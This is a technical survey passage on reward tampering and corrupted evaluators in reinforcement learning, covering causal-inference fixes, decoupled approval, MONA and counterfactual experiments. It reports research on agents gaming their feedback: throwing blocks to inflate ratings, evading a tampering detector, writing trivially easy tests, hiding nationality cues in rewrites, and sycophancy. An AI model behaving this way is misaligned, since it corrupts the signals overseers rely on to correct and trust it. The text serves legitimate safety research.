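ImplicitRM is clearly better, but it still has the identification problem. Wang and colleagues prove that its training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are correct. But the logs show only how often users both like an answer and act on it. If users copy 30% of a certain type of answer, they might like 60% and copy half of those, or like 30% and copy all of them. To separate the two probabilities, the method has to rely on the structure of the networks and the way they are trained. It also assumes that liking and acting are independent for a given prompt and answer, but a user's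 mood could easily affect both. The simulated users in the experiment followed a rule the experimenters had chosen, so the results don't show how well the method would work for real users whose mood has this effect.

### Instruments

If nobody has recorded the trait, an instrument may help. This is a variable Z that shifts the action but has no other connection with the reward. For a binary action and instrument, the effect of the action is

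(E[R | Z=1] − E[R | Z=0]) / (P(A=1 | Z=1) − P(A=1 | Z=0)).

In the chatbot example, suppose the server secretly tosses a coin for each request and, if it lands heads, adds an instruction that makes a long answer more likely. With heads, experts get long answers 90% of the time and others 30%. With tails, the figures are 70% and 10%. Overall, 60% of answers are long with heads and 40% with tails, but approval is 70% either way. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0/0.2 = 0, which is correct, and calculating it didn't require data on who was an expert.

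The difficult condition is that the instrument must affect the reward only through answer length. Suppose the added instruction also makes answers friendlier, which raises approval by 4 points. The formula treats those 4 points as an effect of length and divides them by 0.2, so long answers appear to raise approval by 20 points. A weaker instrument magnifies this error more. If the effect of length differs between users, the formula gives the average effect only for users whose answer length the instrument changed, and only if the instrument never changes anyone's answer length in the opposite direction.

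*Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to an agent that learns from logs over many steps. It requires an instrument that affects the next state only through the action, and noise that enters the state additively. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also covers rewards, but it assumes that the hidden confounders are memoryless, meaning they don't carry over from one step to the next. That assumption might fit passing distractions, but it doesn't fit expertise or a bad mood that lasts all afternoon.

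Loghmani tested an instrument in a simulation where a headline's score was its sentiment plus a tenth of the featured team's popularity, plus noise. Popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit increase in sentiment, so the raw score barely depended on sentiment. A model trained on the raw score wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, compared with 0.45 before any training. Giving the reward model the popularity figure as an extra input raised the average only to 0.52. When Loghmani instead used the instrument to estimate the effect of popularity and subtracted it, the average rose to 0.85, close to the 0.88 from a model trained on sentiment with noise but no popularity effect. A valid instrument can therefore remove most of the distortion when the confounder is recorded and the two effects add up, as the simulation guaranteed.

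### Would random templates be a valid instrument?

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes instrumental variables as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the reward model with long, confident or heavily formatted answers instead of good ones. The suggested instrument is a randomly assigned response template that "constrain[s] format independently of content". Dividing the template's covariance with preference by its covariance with the response is supposed to give the effect of response quality without the influence of surface features.

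A template of this kind fails both requirements. It has to change quality, but if it leaves the content alone, quality stays the same and the formula's denominator is zero. It also has to affect ratings only through quality, but raters are swayed by surface features such as format. Suppose a tidy template raises approval by 5 points through its appearance and also raises quality by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula divides 5 by 0.01, which implies that going from the worst to the best quality would raise approval by 500 points.

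The underlying mistake is visible in Fokoué's own causal graph, where the response affects surface features, which affect the reward model's estimate. Surface features are therefore a mediator between the response and the estimate, not a common cause of the two. Instruments deal with common causes, so even if developers assigned whole responses at random, the formatting would still impress raters. Random templates are useful instead for measuring how much format alone changes ratings.

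A valid instrument for quality would have to improve the work without changing how it looks or how the rater thinks. One candidate is a coin toss that decides whether the agent gets a correct hint about a hidden bug, if the raters don't know about the hints. If the program's length, style and explanation stay the same, any change in the ratings must come from fixing the bug.

In the running example, suppose such a hint raises the success rate under A=0 from 0.4 to 0.6. With independent noises, the average reward rises from 0.52 to 0.68, and the formula gives 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, which is the effect of a finished task on the reward when the evaluator is lax 20% of the time. But this figure applies only to the tasks that succeeded because of the hint. The candidate action may make different tasks succeed, for users with different standards, so the designers still need an assumption to apply the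 figure to A=1. An instrument for A itself would help even less, because it would measure the action's whole effect on reward, including the part that comes from corrupting the evaluator.

### Proxies for a trait nobody recorded

Some user data can hint at expertise, since experts are more likely to use technical terms or sign up with a work email address. Suppose 75% of experts and 25% of other users have a work address. Adjusting for the address as though it were expertise gives approval rates of about 60% for long answers and 80% for short ones, so the false effect of length shrinks only from 24 points to 20.

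Proximal causal inference uses two proxies and does better. W, the outcome-side proxy, must be related to the hidden trait but unaffected by the action. Z, the action-side proxy, may influence the action but must not affect the reward in any other way. Given the trait and the action, Z must also be unrelated to W. Here W can be the work address, which the chatbot never sees, and Z can be the use of technical terms, which might prompt a longer answer. The method looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

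E[R | A=a, Z=z] = E[h(W, a) | A=a, Z=z] for every z,

and then averages it over all users: E[R | do(A=a)] = E[h(W, a)].

With two binary proxies, this amounts to drawing a line through two points. Suppose 75% of experts and 25% of others use technical terms. Among users who received long answers, those who used technical terms have a work address 71.2% of the time and approve 53.1% of answers. Those who didn't use them have a work address 53.6% of the time and approve 67.1%. So approval rises about 0.8 points for each point the share of work addresses falls. That share is 50% across all users, and extending the line to 50% gives an approval rate of 70%. The same calculation for short answers also gives 70%.

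The estimate is an extrapolation, so it needs proxies that are strongly related to the trait. If 55% of experts and 45% of others used technical terms, the two points would be only about 3 percentage points apart on the work-address axis, and an error of one percentage point in either approval rate would move the estimate by four or five percentage points. With richer proxies, the general requirement is completeness, which roughly means that every difference in the hidden trait shows up in the proxies. In *ProximalFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) describe flexible proximal estimators as needing a lot of data, unstable and sensitive to their settings. They use a Bayesian model instead, which stabilizes the estimate with prior assumptions. Its advantage over other methods is largest when the confounding is strong and the proxies are weak, which is also when the prior has the most influence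 on the estimate.

For decisions over many steps, earlier observations can serve as action-side proxies and current ones as outcome-side proxies. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bennett and Kallus use two kinds of bridge function, one in the role of a predicted reward and the other in the role of an inverse propensity weight. They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients whose doctor knew their diabetes status, which the data recorded only in part. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive estimators failed. In *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Venkatesh and Malikopoulos estimate separate bridge functions for the reward and the next observation, so that an agent can plan with a corrected model of its environment.

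Proxies can also help with a trait that affects both the task and the evaluator. Take the randomized trial with experts and others, where the true average untouched reward was 0.70. Let g(W) be a function whose average among users with Z=z equals the rate of lax evaluation among those users under A=0, for each value of z. In this example, g is 0 for users with a work address and 0.4 for everyone else. Then

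P(S₁=1 and Θ₀=1) = E[S × g(W) | do(A=1)].

In a quarter of the A=1 episodes, the task succeeds and the user has no work address, so the probability is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. This gives 0.70 without anyone recording who is an expert.

The designers need a way to tell when the evaluator is lax, and the proxies must be related to the task result and the evaluator state only through expertise. The designers must also assume that S₁ is independent of Θ₀ among experts, and likewise among other users. A second hidden trait that the proxies don't reflect, such as mood, would violate this independence assumption, and the 0.70 would be wrong however large the trial.

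## What can feedback on actions not taken supply when the feedback can be corrupted?

An agent usually gets feedback only on what it has just done. If an action corrupts the evaluator, every rating of that action comes from a corrupted evaluator, however often the agent repeats it. The designers could instead ask for ratings of actions the agent hasn't taken. This can help, but only if they make some assumption about how corruption distorts the ratings.

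### Why corruption needs a limit

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, and the agent observes C_s(r(s)). In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1, while the functions for other rooms leave the reward alone. (The true reward is the untouched reward if "corruption" covers only the agent's effects on the evaluator, and the intended reward if it also covers the evaluator's own mistakes.)

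Language models can show the same gap between observed and true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put several models in simple gridworlds without describing the task. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but a special square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. The gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on observed reward in other gridworlds from the same collection.

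Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one whose true reward is 1 − r(s). If the second environment has the corruption function C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), its observed reward is C′_s(1 − r(s)) = C_s(r(s)), the same as in the first. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t.

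Suppose the best policy in the original environment collects M and the worst collects m. The best policy in the mirror image then collects t − m. An agent that collects G in the original collects t − G in the mirror image, so its regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem. For example, if M is 100 and m is 0, an agent that collects 80 in the original has a regret of 20 there and 80 in the mirror image. The agent minimizes the larger of its two regrets by collecting 50 in the original, which gives it a regret of 50 in each environment.

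The robot could decide that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one. Data from human experts can be ambiguous in the same way. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that records of an expert's actions may fit several different experts if we don't know how much the records were corrupted. For example, if 20% of the recorded actions look random, the expert may choose at random 20% of the time, or may always choose the same action and the records were corrupted.

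### Reasoning about corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that corruption is limited. The designers know that certain states are safe, for example because the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also simplify the environment by assuming that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that many states have high true reward.

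Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. The same is true of an agent that starts with a prior over true rewards and corruption functions, updates that prior on what it observes, and maximises expected true reward. In the worst case, the average regret per step with n risky states approaches 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 for 100 states.

After exploring, the second agent settles in the state it believes has the highest true reward. But it could have made the same observations in an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Such an environment needs only two corrupt states. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never finds evidence against its choice and stays there forever. This is a worst-case result. The agent's prior may make such an environment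 very unlikely, and an agent with an accurate prior could do well on average.

Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can usually avoid corrupt states, if they are rare, by picking at random among the states with high observed reward. The agent does this without ever finding out which rewards are true. In the same easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

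Other researchers limit corruption differently. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes that each observed reward has a fixed probability of being arbitrary. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) lets an adversary choose which labels to flip but caps the number of flips. Neither limit suits an action that corrupts its own evaluator, because the action may corrupt its feedback every time it is taken, and the total grows as training continues.

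Designers can correct for errors in the feedback if they have error rates measured under the action that corrupts it. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses a table of how often each true reward appears as each observed reward. In the running example with independent noises, the evaluator passes a failed task with probability 0.7 under A=1. The observed average of 0.88 therefore implies a success rate of (0.88 − 0.7)/0.3 = 0.6, which is correct. Using the error rate measured under A=0, which is 0.2, would incorrectly give (0.88 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.85.

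### Judging a state from somewhere else

In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can receive a report about the reward of a state it is not in. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. The short circuit affects only reports that the robot receives in the shower, so the robot can use the report it receives in the kitchen to detect the false reward.

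They prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can get reports about each state from

- at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

A report from a safe state is always correct. With reports from more than 2q states, the correct ones agree with each other and outnumber the false ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The agent must also be able to move between all the states. In the proof, it moves at random until it has collected every report.

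The expected time is finite but may be very long. The proof's upper bound is 4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored more systematically would probably need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two states, of which at most one is corrupt. Rewards are either 0 or 1.

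| | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | state 1: 0, state 2: 1 | state 1: 0, state 2: 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | state 1: 0 | state 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the two reports could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1. With ordinary feedback, either state's report of its own reward might be false.

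The theorem requires more than 2q states, which means at least three when q is 1. This example has fewer, but it works because the reports happen to agree. If the report in state 2 gave both states a reward of 1, the agent couldn't tell whether state 1 was worth 0 or 1 until it had a third report.

The theorem treats corruption as tied to particular states, such as being in a shower with a faulty sensor, but human evaluators' errors often aren't. A rater who overvalues long answers will do so in whatever state the agent asks, and if the agent has permanently changed the rater's standards, moving to another state won't restore them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They suggest different assumptions for irrational or mistaken people.

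*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares majority votes with trusted checks when there are several evaluators. In its gridworld, a "candy" square has a true reward of −0.1, but 80% of the evaluators report +10, so an agent that uses the average or median report goes to the candy. The paper's method occasionally compares the evaluators' reports with a trusted check. The check gives a reward of −50 for stepping into lava, but the biased evaluators report only −1, so they quickly lose their influence and the agent learns the intended behaviour.

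In a simpler test, a standard method based on consensus worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed once most were. The trusted checks still worked when 80% were biased but not at 100%, because no accurate evaluator was left. The check also has to expose the relevant bias. In the gridworld it covered only lava, so evaluators accurate about lava but wrong about candy would presumably have kept their influence. The proof rules this out by assuming that biased evaluators disagree with the check more than accurate ones do.

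### Asking about another action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping the agent's current state but asking for feedback on a different action than the one it takes. The feedback is a supervisor's approval, which rates how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval at each step without adding up future rewards.

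A supervisor could avoid corruption by rating each action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait every time. Decoupled approval aims for a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the training procedure does the following:

1. In state s, it draws an action a from the current policy π, and the agent takes it.
2. It independently draws a query k from the same policy and asks the supervisor to rate k.
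3. It receives the rating d = δ(s,k) + c(s′). Here δ(s,k) is the true approval of k, and c(s′) is the corruption in the state s′ that followed action a.
4. It changes the policy's parameters θ by α × d × ∇log π(k|s), where α is a step size.

The gradient ∇log π(k|s) is the direction that makes k more likely, so a high rating makes the policy choose k more often. If k were always the action just taken, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

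The important assumption is that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. It may depend on the action taken but not on the action the supervisor is asked about. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as it would be without corruption. The average splits into two parts:

E[d × ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) × ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)].

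The second part is a product of two averages because a, which determines the corruption, is independent of k. The last factor is Σ_k π(k|s) ∇log π(k|s) = Σ_k ∇π(k|s), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the part with the true approvals remains.

For example, suppose two actions have true approvals of 1 and 0, and taking the second adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The policy chooses each action half the time.

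| | Average rating of action 1 | Average rating of action 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary feedback | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Decoupled feedback | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With ordinary feedback, the second action always receives its own bonus. A query about either action has a 50% chance of coinciding with the bonus when feedback is decoupled, so the average feedback for each action rises by 5.

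If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the first action, the average update (leaving out the step size) is 0.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25 with decoupled feedback. Without corruption it would also be 0.25 (0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0). With ordinary feedback it is −2.25, so training makes the better action less likely.

The average update is correct, but single updates are noisy, ranging in this example from −5 to 5.5, compared with 0 to 0.5 without corruption. Estimating the direction with the same precision would take about 220 times as many samples as without corruption.

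### Differences in approval, not its level

Decoupled approval recovers how much better one action is than another, but not how good either is. In the example, the four combinations of action and query give ratings of 1, 0, 11 and 10. The ratings would be the same if the true approvals were 11 and 10 and the *first* action subtracted 10 from every rating. To determine how good each action is, the designers would need to know that a particular action leaves the ratings unchanged.

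Differences in approval are enough to choose between actions. Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action in each state. For a Q-learning version of the method, Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between these values converge to the differences in true approval, but they do not claim that the values themselves converge to true approval.

Approval also differs from the untouched reward in what it measures. R(S₁;Θ₀) scores the results that the agent's action produced, while approval of an action not taken depends on the supervisor's prediction of its results. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to predict these results accurately. They acknowledge that this is harder when the supervisor never sees the action's results.

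The running example violates the assumption about corruption, because a lax evaluator rates everything 1 instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose a checking evaluator rates each proposed action by its success rate, 0.6 for A=1 and 0.4 for A=0, and a lax one rates both 1. The average ratings then depend on how often the agent takes A=1.

| How often the agent takes A=1 | Probability of a lax evaluator | Average rating of A=1 | Average rating of A=0 | Difference |
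|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Half the time | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Always | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The ranking of the actions is correct in every row, but the difference between their ratings shrinks as the evaluator becomes lax more often. If the evaluator were always lax, both ratings would be 1 and the agent would learn nothing from them. The first row matches the average untouched rewards calculated earlier for independent noises, because an agent that always takes A=0 leaves the evaluator as the safe policy would. Once the agent also takes A=1, the ratings come partly from an evaluator that the agent has changed.

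*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds a similar shrinkage in a training method that compares answers within a group. If an error reverses all the test results in a group with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 0.3, the update has the right direction but only 40% of the correct size, and above p = 0.5 it points the wrong way. According to the paper, this result depends on this kind of error and doesn't hold for faulty verifiers in general.

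### When the policy itself is a confounder

Drawing the action and the query independently at each step doesn't keep them independent over the whole of training, because both depend on the policy, which changes. When the policy favours a corrupting action, the agent takes that action and asks about it more often, so the policy is a common cause of the query and the corruption.

Suppose a policy chooses between the same two actions, with true approvals of 1 and 0, and picks the second 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second half. The average ratings are 10 for the first action and 9 for the second in the first half, then 2 and 1 in the second half. The first action is rated 1 point higher in both halves, but most queries about the second action come from the first half, when ratings were high. Pooling all the ratings gives averages of 2.8 for the first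 action and 8.2 for the second, so the worse action looks much better.

A Q-learning agent can make this mistake because its stored values combine ratings from different stages of training. Uesato and colleagues correct it by weighting each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that query, much like inverse propensity weighting for users who seldom leave ratings. In the example, this restores the averages to 6 and 5.

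Each version ran 100 times on this two-action problem, with random starting values. A run succeeded if the agent favoured the better action more than 80% of the time. The corrected version succeeded in 98% of runs, the uncorrected version in 15%, and Q-learning with ordinary approval in none. The policy-gradient version, which needs no such correction because each update is right on average under the current policy, succeeded in 95%. In the other runs, it initially favoured the corrupting action so strongly that it hardly explored.

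### Experiments with feedback the agent can move

To test decoupled approval in a richer environment, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. All feedback to the agent passes through physical objects in that world. A pair of blocks stores a number as the distance between them along one axis, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block changes the next reading, while moving the other shifts every later reading.

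In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They simulated approval with a network trained on rewards the agent could not corrupt, and they did not design it to penalise tampering.

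| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
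| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval tampered no more often than the agent trained on secure rewards. The secure-reward agent had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably moved the blocks by accident. The agent with ordinary approval collected apples until it came across a block, threw the block to raise its rating, and went back to collecting apples.

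Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself. An agent that maximises only its current approval doesn't try to create future opportunities to tamper. The approval network also contained information about the task from secure rewards, which the ordinary agent didn't have. Comparing the two kinds of approval is therefore the fairest test of decoupling. In that comparison, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. Each result averages only two training runs, but for these agents the runs differed by less than 3 percentage points.

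When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, it caught all the tampering. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

Agents that learned by imitation did well with secure demonstrations, but when the demonstrations came through the blocks, one imitation method earned about half as much and another about a quarter. The blocks encoded each demonstrated action as a number, so a constant shift changed which action the agent learned to copy, but the same shift would leave differences in approval unchanged.

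Decoupling made little difference when the approval network discouraged tampering. In a second task, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, Uesato and colleagues trained the approver to penalise tampering. Every approval agent then tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling helped much more in 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 4 actions each, where the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in every problem, while the ordinary policy-gradient agent did so in only 35% of them.

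These random problems satisfy the assumption that corruption adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't strictly satisfy it, so its results suggest that the method can work despite some deviation. But in REALab, a block moved a given distance shifts the ratings of all actions by a similar amount. Neither experiment tested an action that mainly improves its own ratings.

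### Corruption that favours one answer

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. Suppose the second action in the earlier example adds 10 only to ratings of itself, like a sales pitch that makes a user keen on one product. If the policy takes that action with probability p, the decoupled ratings average 1 for the first action and 10p for the second. When p is 0.5, the averages are 1 and 5, so training reinforces the wrong action even though the agent drew its action and query independently.

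If p is below 0.1, the first action still has the higher average rating, and training makes the second even rarer. Above 0.1, training makes the second action more common, which raises its ratings further. So the outcome depends on where the policy starts. Uesato and colleagues suggest that weaker guarantees might be possible when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave this to future work.

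Lasting changes in people's preferences cause a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because the resulting preferences are easier to satisfy. The user then rates proposals for more games highly, whatever the assistant has just done. Decoupling doesn't remove this distortion, because the user also rates randomly drawn queries according to the changed preferences.

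In other cases the distortion is in the answer the supervisor judges. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers language models whose better answers tend to contain an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand. People who choose the better answers also reinforce the bias. This happens whether the model has sent the answer to a user or only submitted it for rating, because the rater reads the same text either way.

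### Approval without decoupling

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop the approval half of decoupled approval in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. It doesn't use feedback on actions the agent hasn't taken. They describe decoupled approval as a similar approach that makes stronger assumptions.

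In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for writing valid tests, even very easy ones, and for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests, and its code scored well on these but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on the good tests. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, because the later reward for passing them didn't affect how the model learned to write them.

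Under MONA, the model still has a reason to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because a single answer is enough to win approval.

The overseer's estimate also must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to grant the loan. In their artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. They based the approval for each rewrite on whether a frozen copy of the model made the correct decision from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen copy used these hints.

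This restriction makes MONA unsuitable for estimating the untouched reward. R(S₁;Θ₀) depends on whether the task succeeded, and MONA keeps that kind of information out of the approval. An overseer who wrongly expects a program to work will approve of it under MONA, and its later failure won't correct the rating.

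## Can an experiment show the evaluator one action while the task receives another?

In an ordinary trial, the task and the evaluator both receive the action that the experimenter sets, so S₁ and Θ₀ never occur in the same episode. But in some systems the experimenter can give them different actions. For example, if a rater learns the agent's action only from a transcript, the experimenter can edit the transcript without changing the work. The rater then responds as though A=0, while the work is what the agent produced under A=1. The reward in that episode is R(S₁;Θ₀), so its average over many episodes is the average untouched reward, whatever hidden cause links S and Θ.

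### Recording a choice before overruling it

This kind of experiment grew out of research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preference depends on whether the gambler is drunk and on the machines' blinking lights. The casino knows this and lowers the payout on the machine each gambler is likely to prefer.

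| Chance of winning | Machine the gambler prefers | Other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober gamblers | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk gamblers | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 15% | 45% |

Half the gamblers are drunk, so gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time. State inspectors, who require a payout of at least 30%, assign gamblers to machines at random and find that each machine pays exactly 30%. An algorithm that compares the machines' average payouts also finds no difference between them. But if the experimenter stops each gambler and records which machine they were about to play before assigning one at random, the records will show that gamblers should always play the machine they were not about to play.

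Bareinboim and colleagues generalize this into a rule of choosing the option with the highest average reward among cases with the same intention. The earlier subtraction method would also give the 45% here, but only because there are two machines.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical. Developers can overrule an agent in training more easily, but the action they enforce still reaches both the task and the evaluator, so they get figures like the earlier 0.44, not the untouched reward of A=1.

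### Changing the action for one effect only

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a more general procedure called counterfactual randomization. The experimenter randomizes the value that some of a variable's direct effects receive. The variable itself keeps its natural value, and its other effects still respond to that value.

In their main example, auditors suspect that an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage penalises certain car colours. Colour may also affect speed, because other drivers and pedestrians react to a red car. The auditors want to know how often a blue car, driven exactly as it was, would get a ticket if the system saw it as red. Assigning drivers to cars at random doesn't answer this, because a red car changes both the driving and the footage. So the auditors recolour the car in the video, after its speed is fixed.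 Each edited video then combines the speed of a blue car with the system's response to a red one.

The method works because the pixels are what Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual mediator. The car's colour reaches the ticketing system through them, the system can recover the colour from them, and changing them doesn't affect the car's speed. If the system also looked up the colour in a registration database, editing the video wouldn't be enough. If traits that make people buy blue cars also affect the footage, the result applies only to people who bought blue cars, unless the auditors also assign the cars at random.

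Another of their examples has the same causal structure as the running example. A college screens applicants for admission with one model and for scholarships with another. Both models read the same CV and may share hidden biases from past decisions. The college wants to know how often an applicant would pass the admissions screen as a member of one race and fail the scholarship screen as a member of another. The shared biases make this impossible to calculate from ordinary experiments. But each model reads its own copy of the CV, so testers can put a different name on each copy.

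Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 classifiers trained with each kind of fairness measure. Nearly half of those trained with measures from ordinary experiments still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points, while those trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always met the requirement. The method assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race.

### A trial with four combinations

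Raghavan and Bareinboim's procedure applies directly to the running example, although they don't discuss reward tampering. Suppose the experimenter tosses one coin to choose the action the task receives and another to choose the action the evaluator receives. The table shows the average reward in the three earlier models that could not be distinguished by any ordinary trial.

| Task receives | Evaluator receives | Overlap | Independent noises | No overlap |
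|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=0 | A=0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A=1 | A=1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A=0 | A=1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A=1 | A=0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

An ordinary trial covers only the top two rows. The models differ in the bottom row, which is the average untouched reward of A=1. With 2,400 episodes of the kind in that row, the standard error is at most 0.01. Nobody has to record or even identify the hidden cause, because it affects the task and the evaluator in these episodes as it normally would. In the earlier example with experts and other users, the bottom row would be 0.70, and finding it would require no data on who was an expert.

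The experiment also tests the independence assumption behind the figure of 0.68. If S₁ and Θ₀ are independent, both will equal 1 in 12% of the episodes in the bottom row. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, develop causal diagrams whose assumptions can all, in principle, be tested this way. They find that diagrams with stronger assumptions can answer more questions but are harder to refute by experiment.

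### When the evaluator can receive a different action

This separation is often easy in software. Suppose A=1 means that the agent rewrites both a program and its tests. The experimenter can let it do so, copy only the program into a clean environment, and run the original tests on it there. The task stays the same, so if a difficult task makes the program more likely to fail and the original tests more likely to miss the failure, the experiment preserves that relationship.

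With a human rater, the experimenter needs something to edit, such as a message from the agent. Suppose the agent does better work under A=1 but also sends the rater a flattering message. The experimenter can replace that message with the one the agent sends under the safe policy. This works if the action changes the rater's standards only through the message, and if the replacement has no effect of its own. But a message that doesn't fit the work may make the rater suspicious, which would not have happened under either action.

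An experimenter can't show the evaluator a different action when the real one affects the evaluator directly, with no message or recording to edit. For example, a welding robot might overheat the sensor that scores it. The same problem arises when the evaluator takes part in the task. In an earlier example, the agent asks a rater clarifying questions, and the answers help it finish the work. If the questions also change how the rater judges the result, the experimenter can't separate the two effects, because the rater has to hear the questions to answer them.

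Another rater's judgement would be unaffected by the questions. But using another rater would also break any link between the first rater's traits and the success of the task, so the result would be 0.68 in all three models above, as with a fresh draw of Θ₀.

### Each case passes through each mechanism once

Raghavan and Bareinboim base their theory on the assumption that an experiment can pass a case through each causal mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reverses a drug's effect, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second test is effectively a test on a different patient. Within one case, different mechanisms can receive different values of the same variable, as long as each mechanism receives only one.

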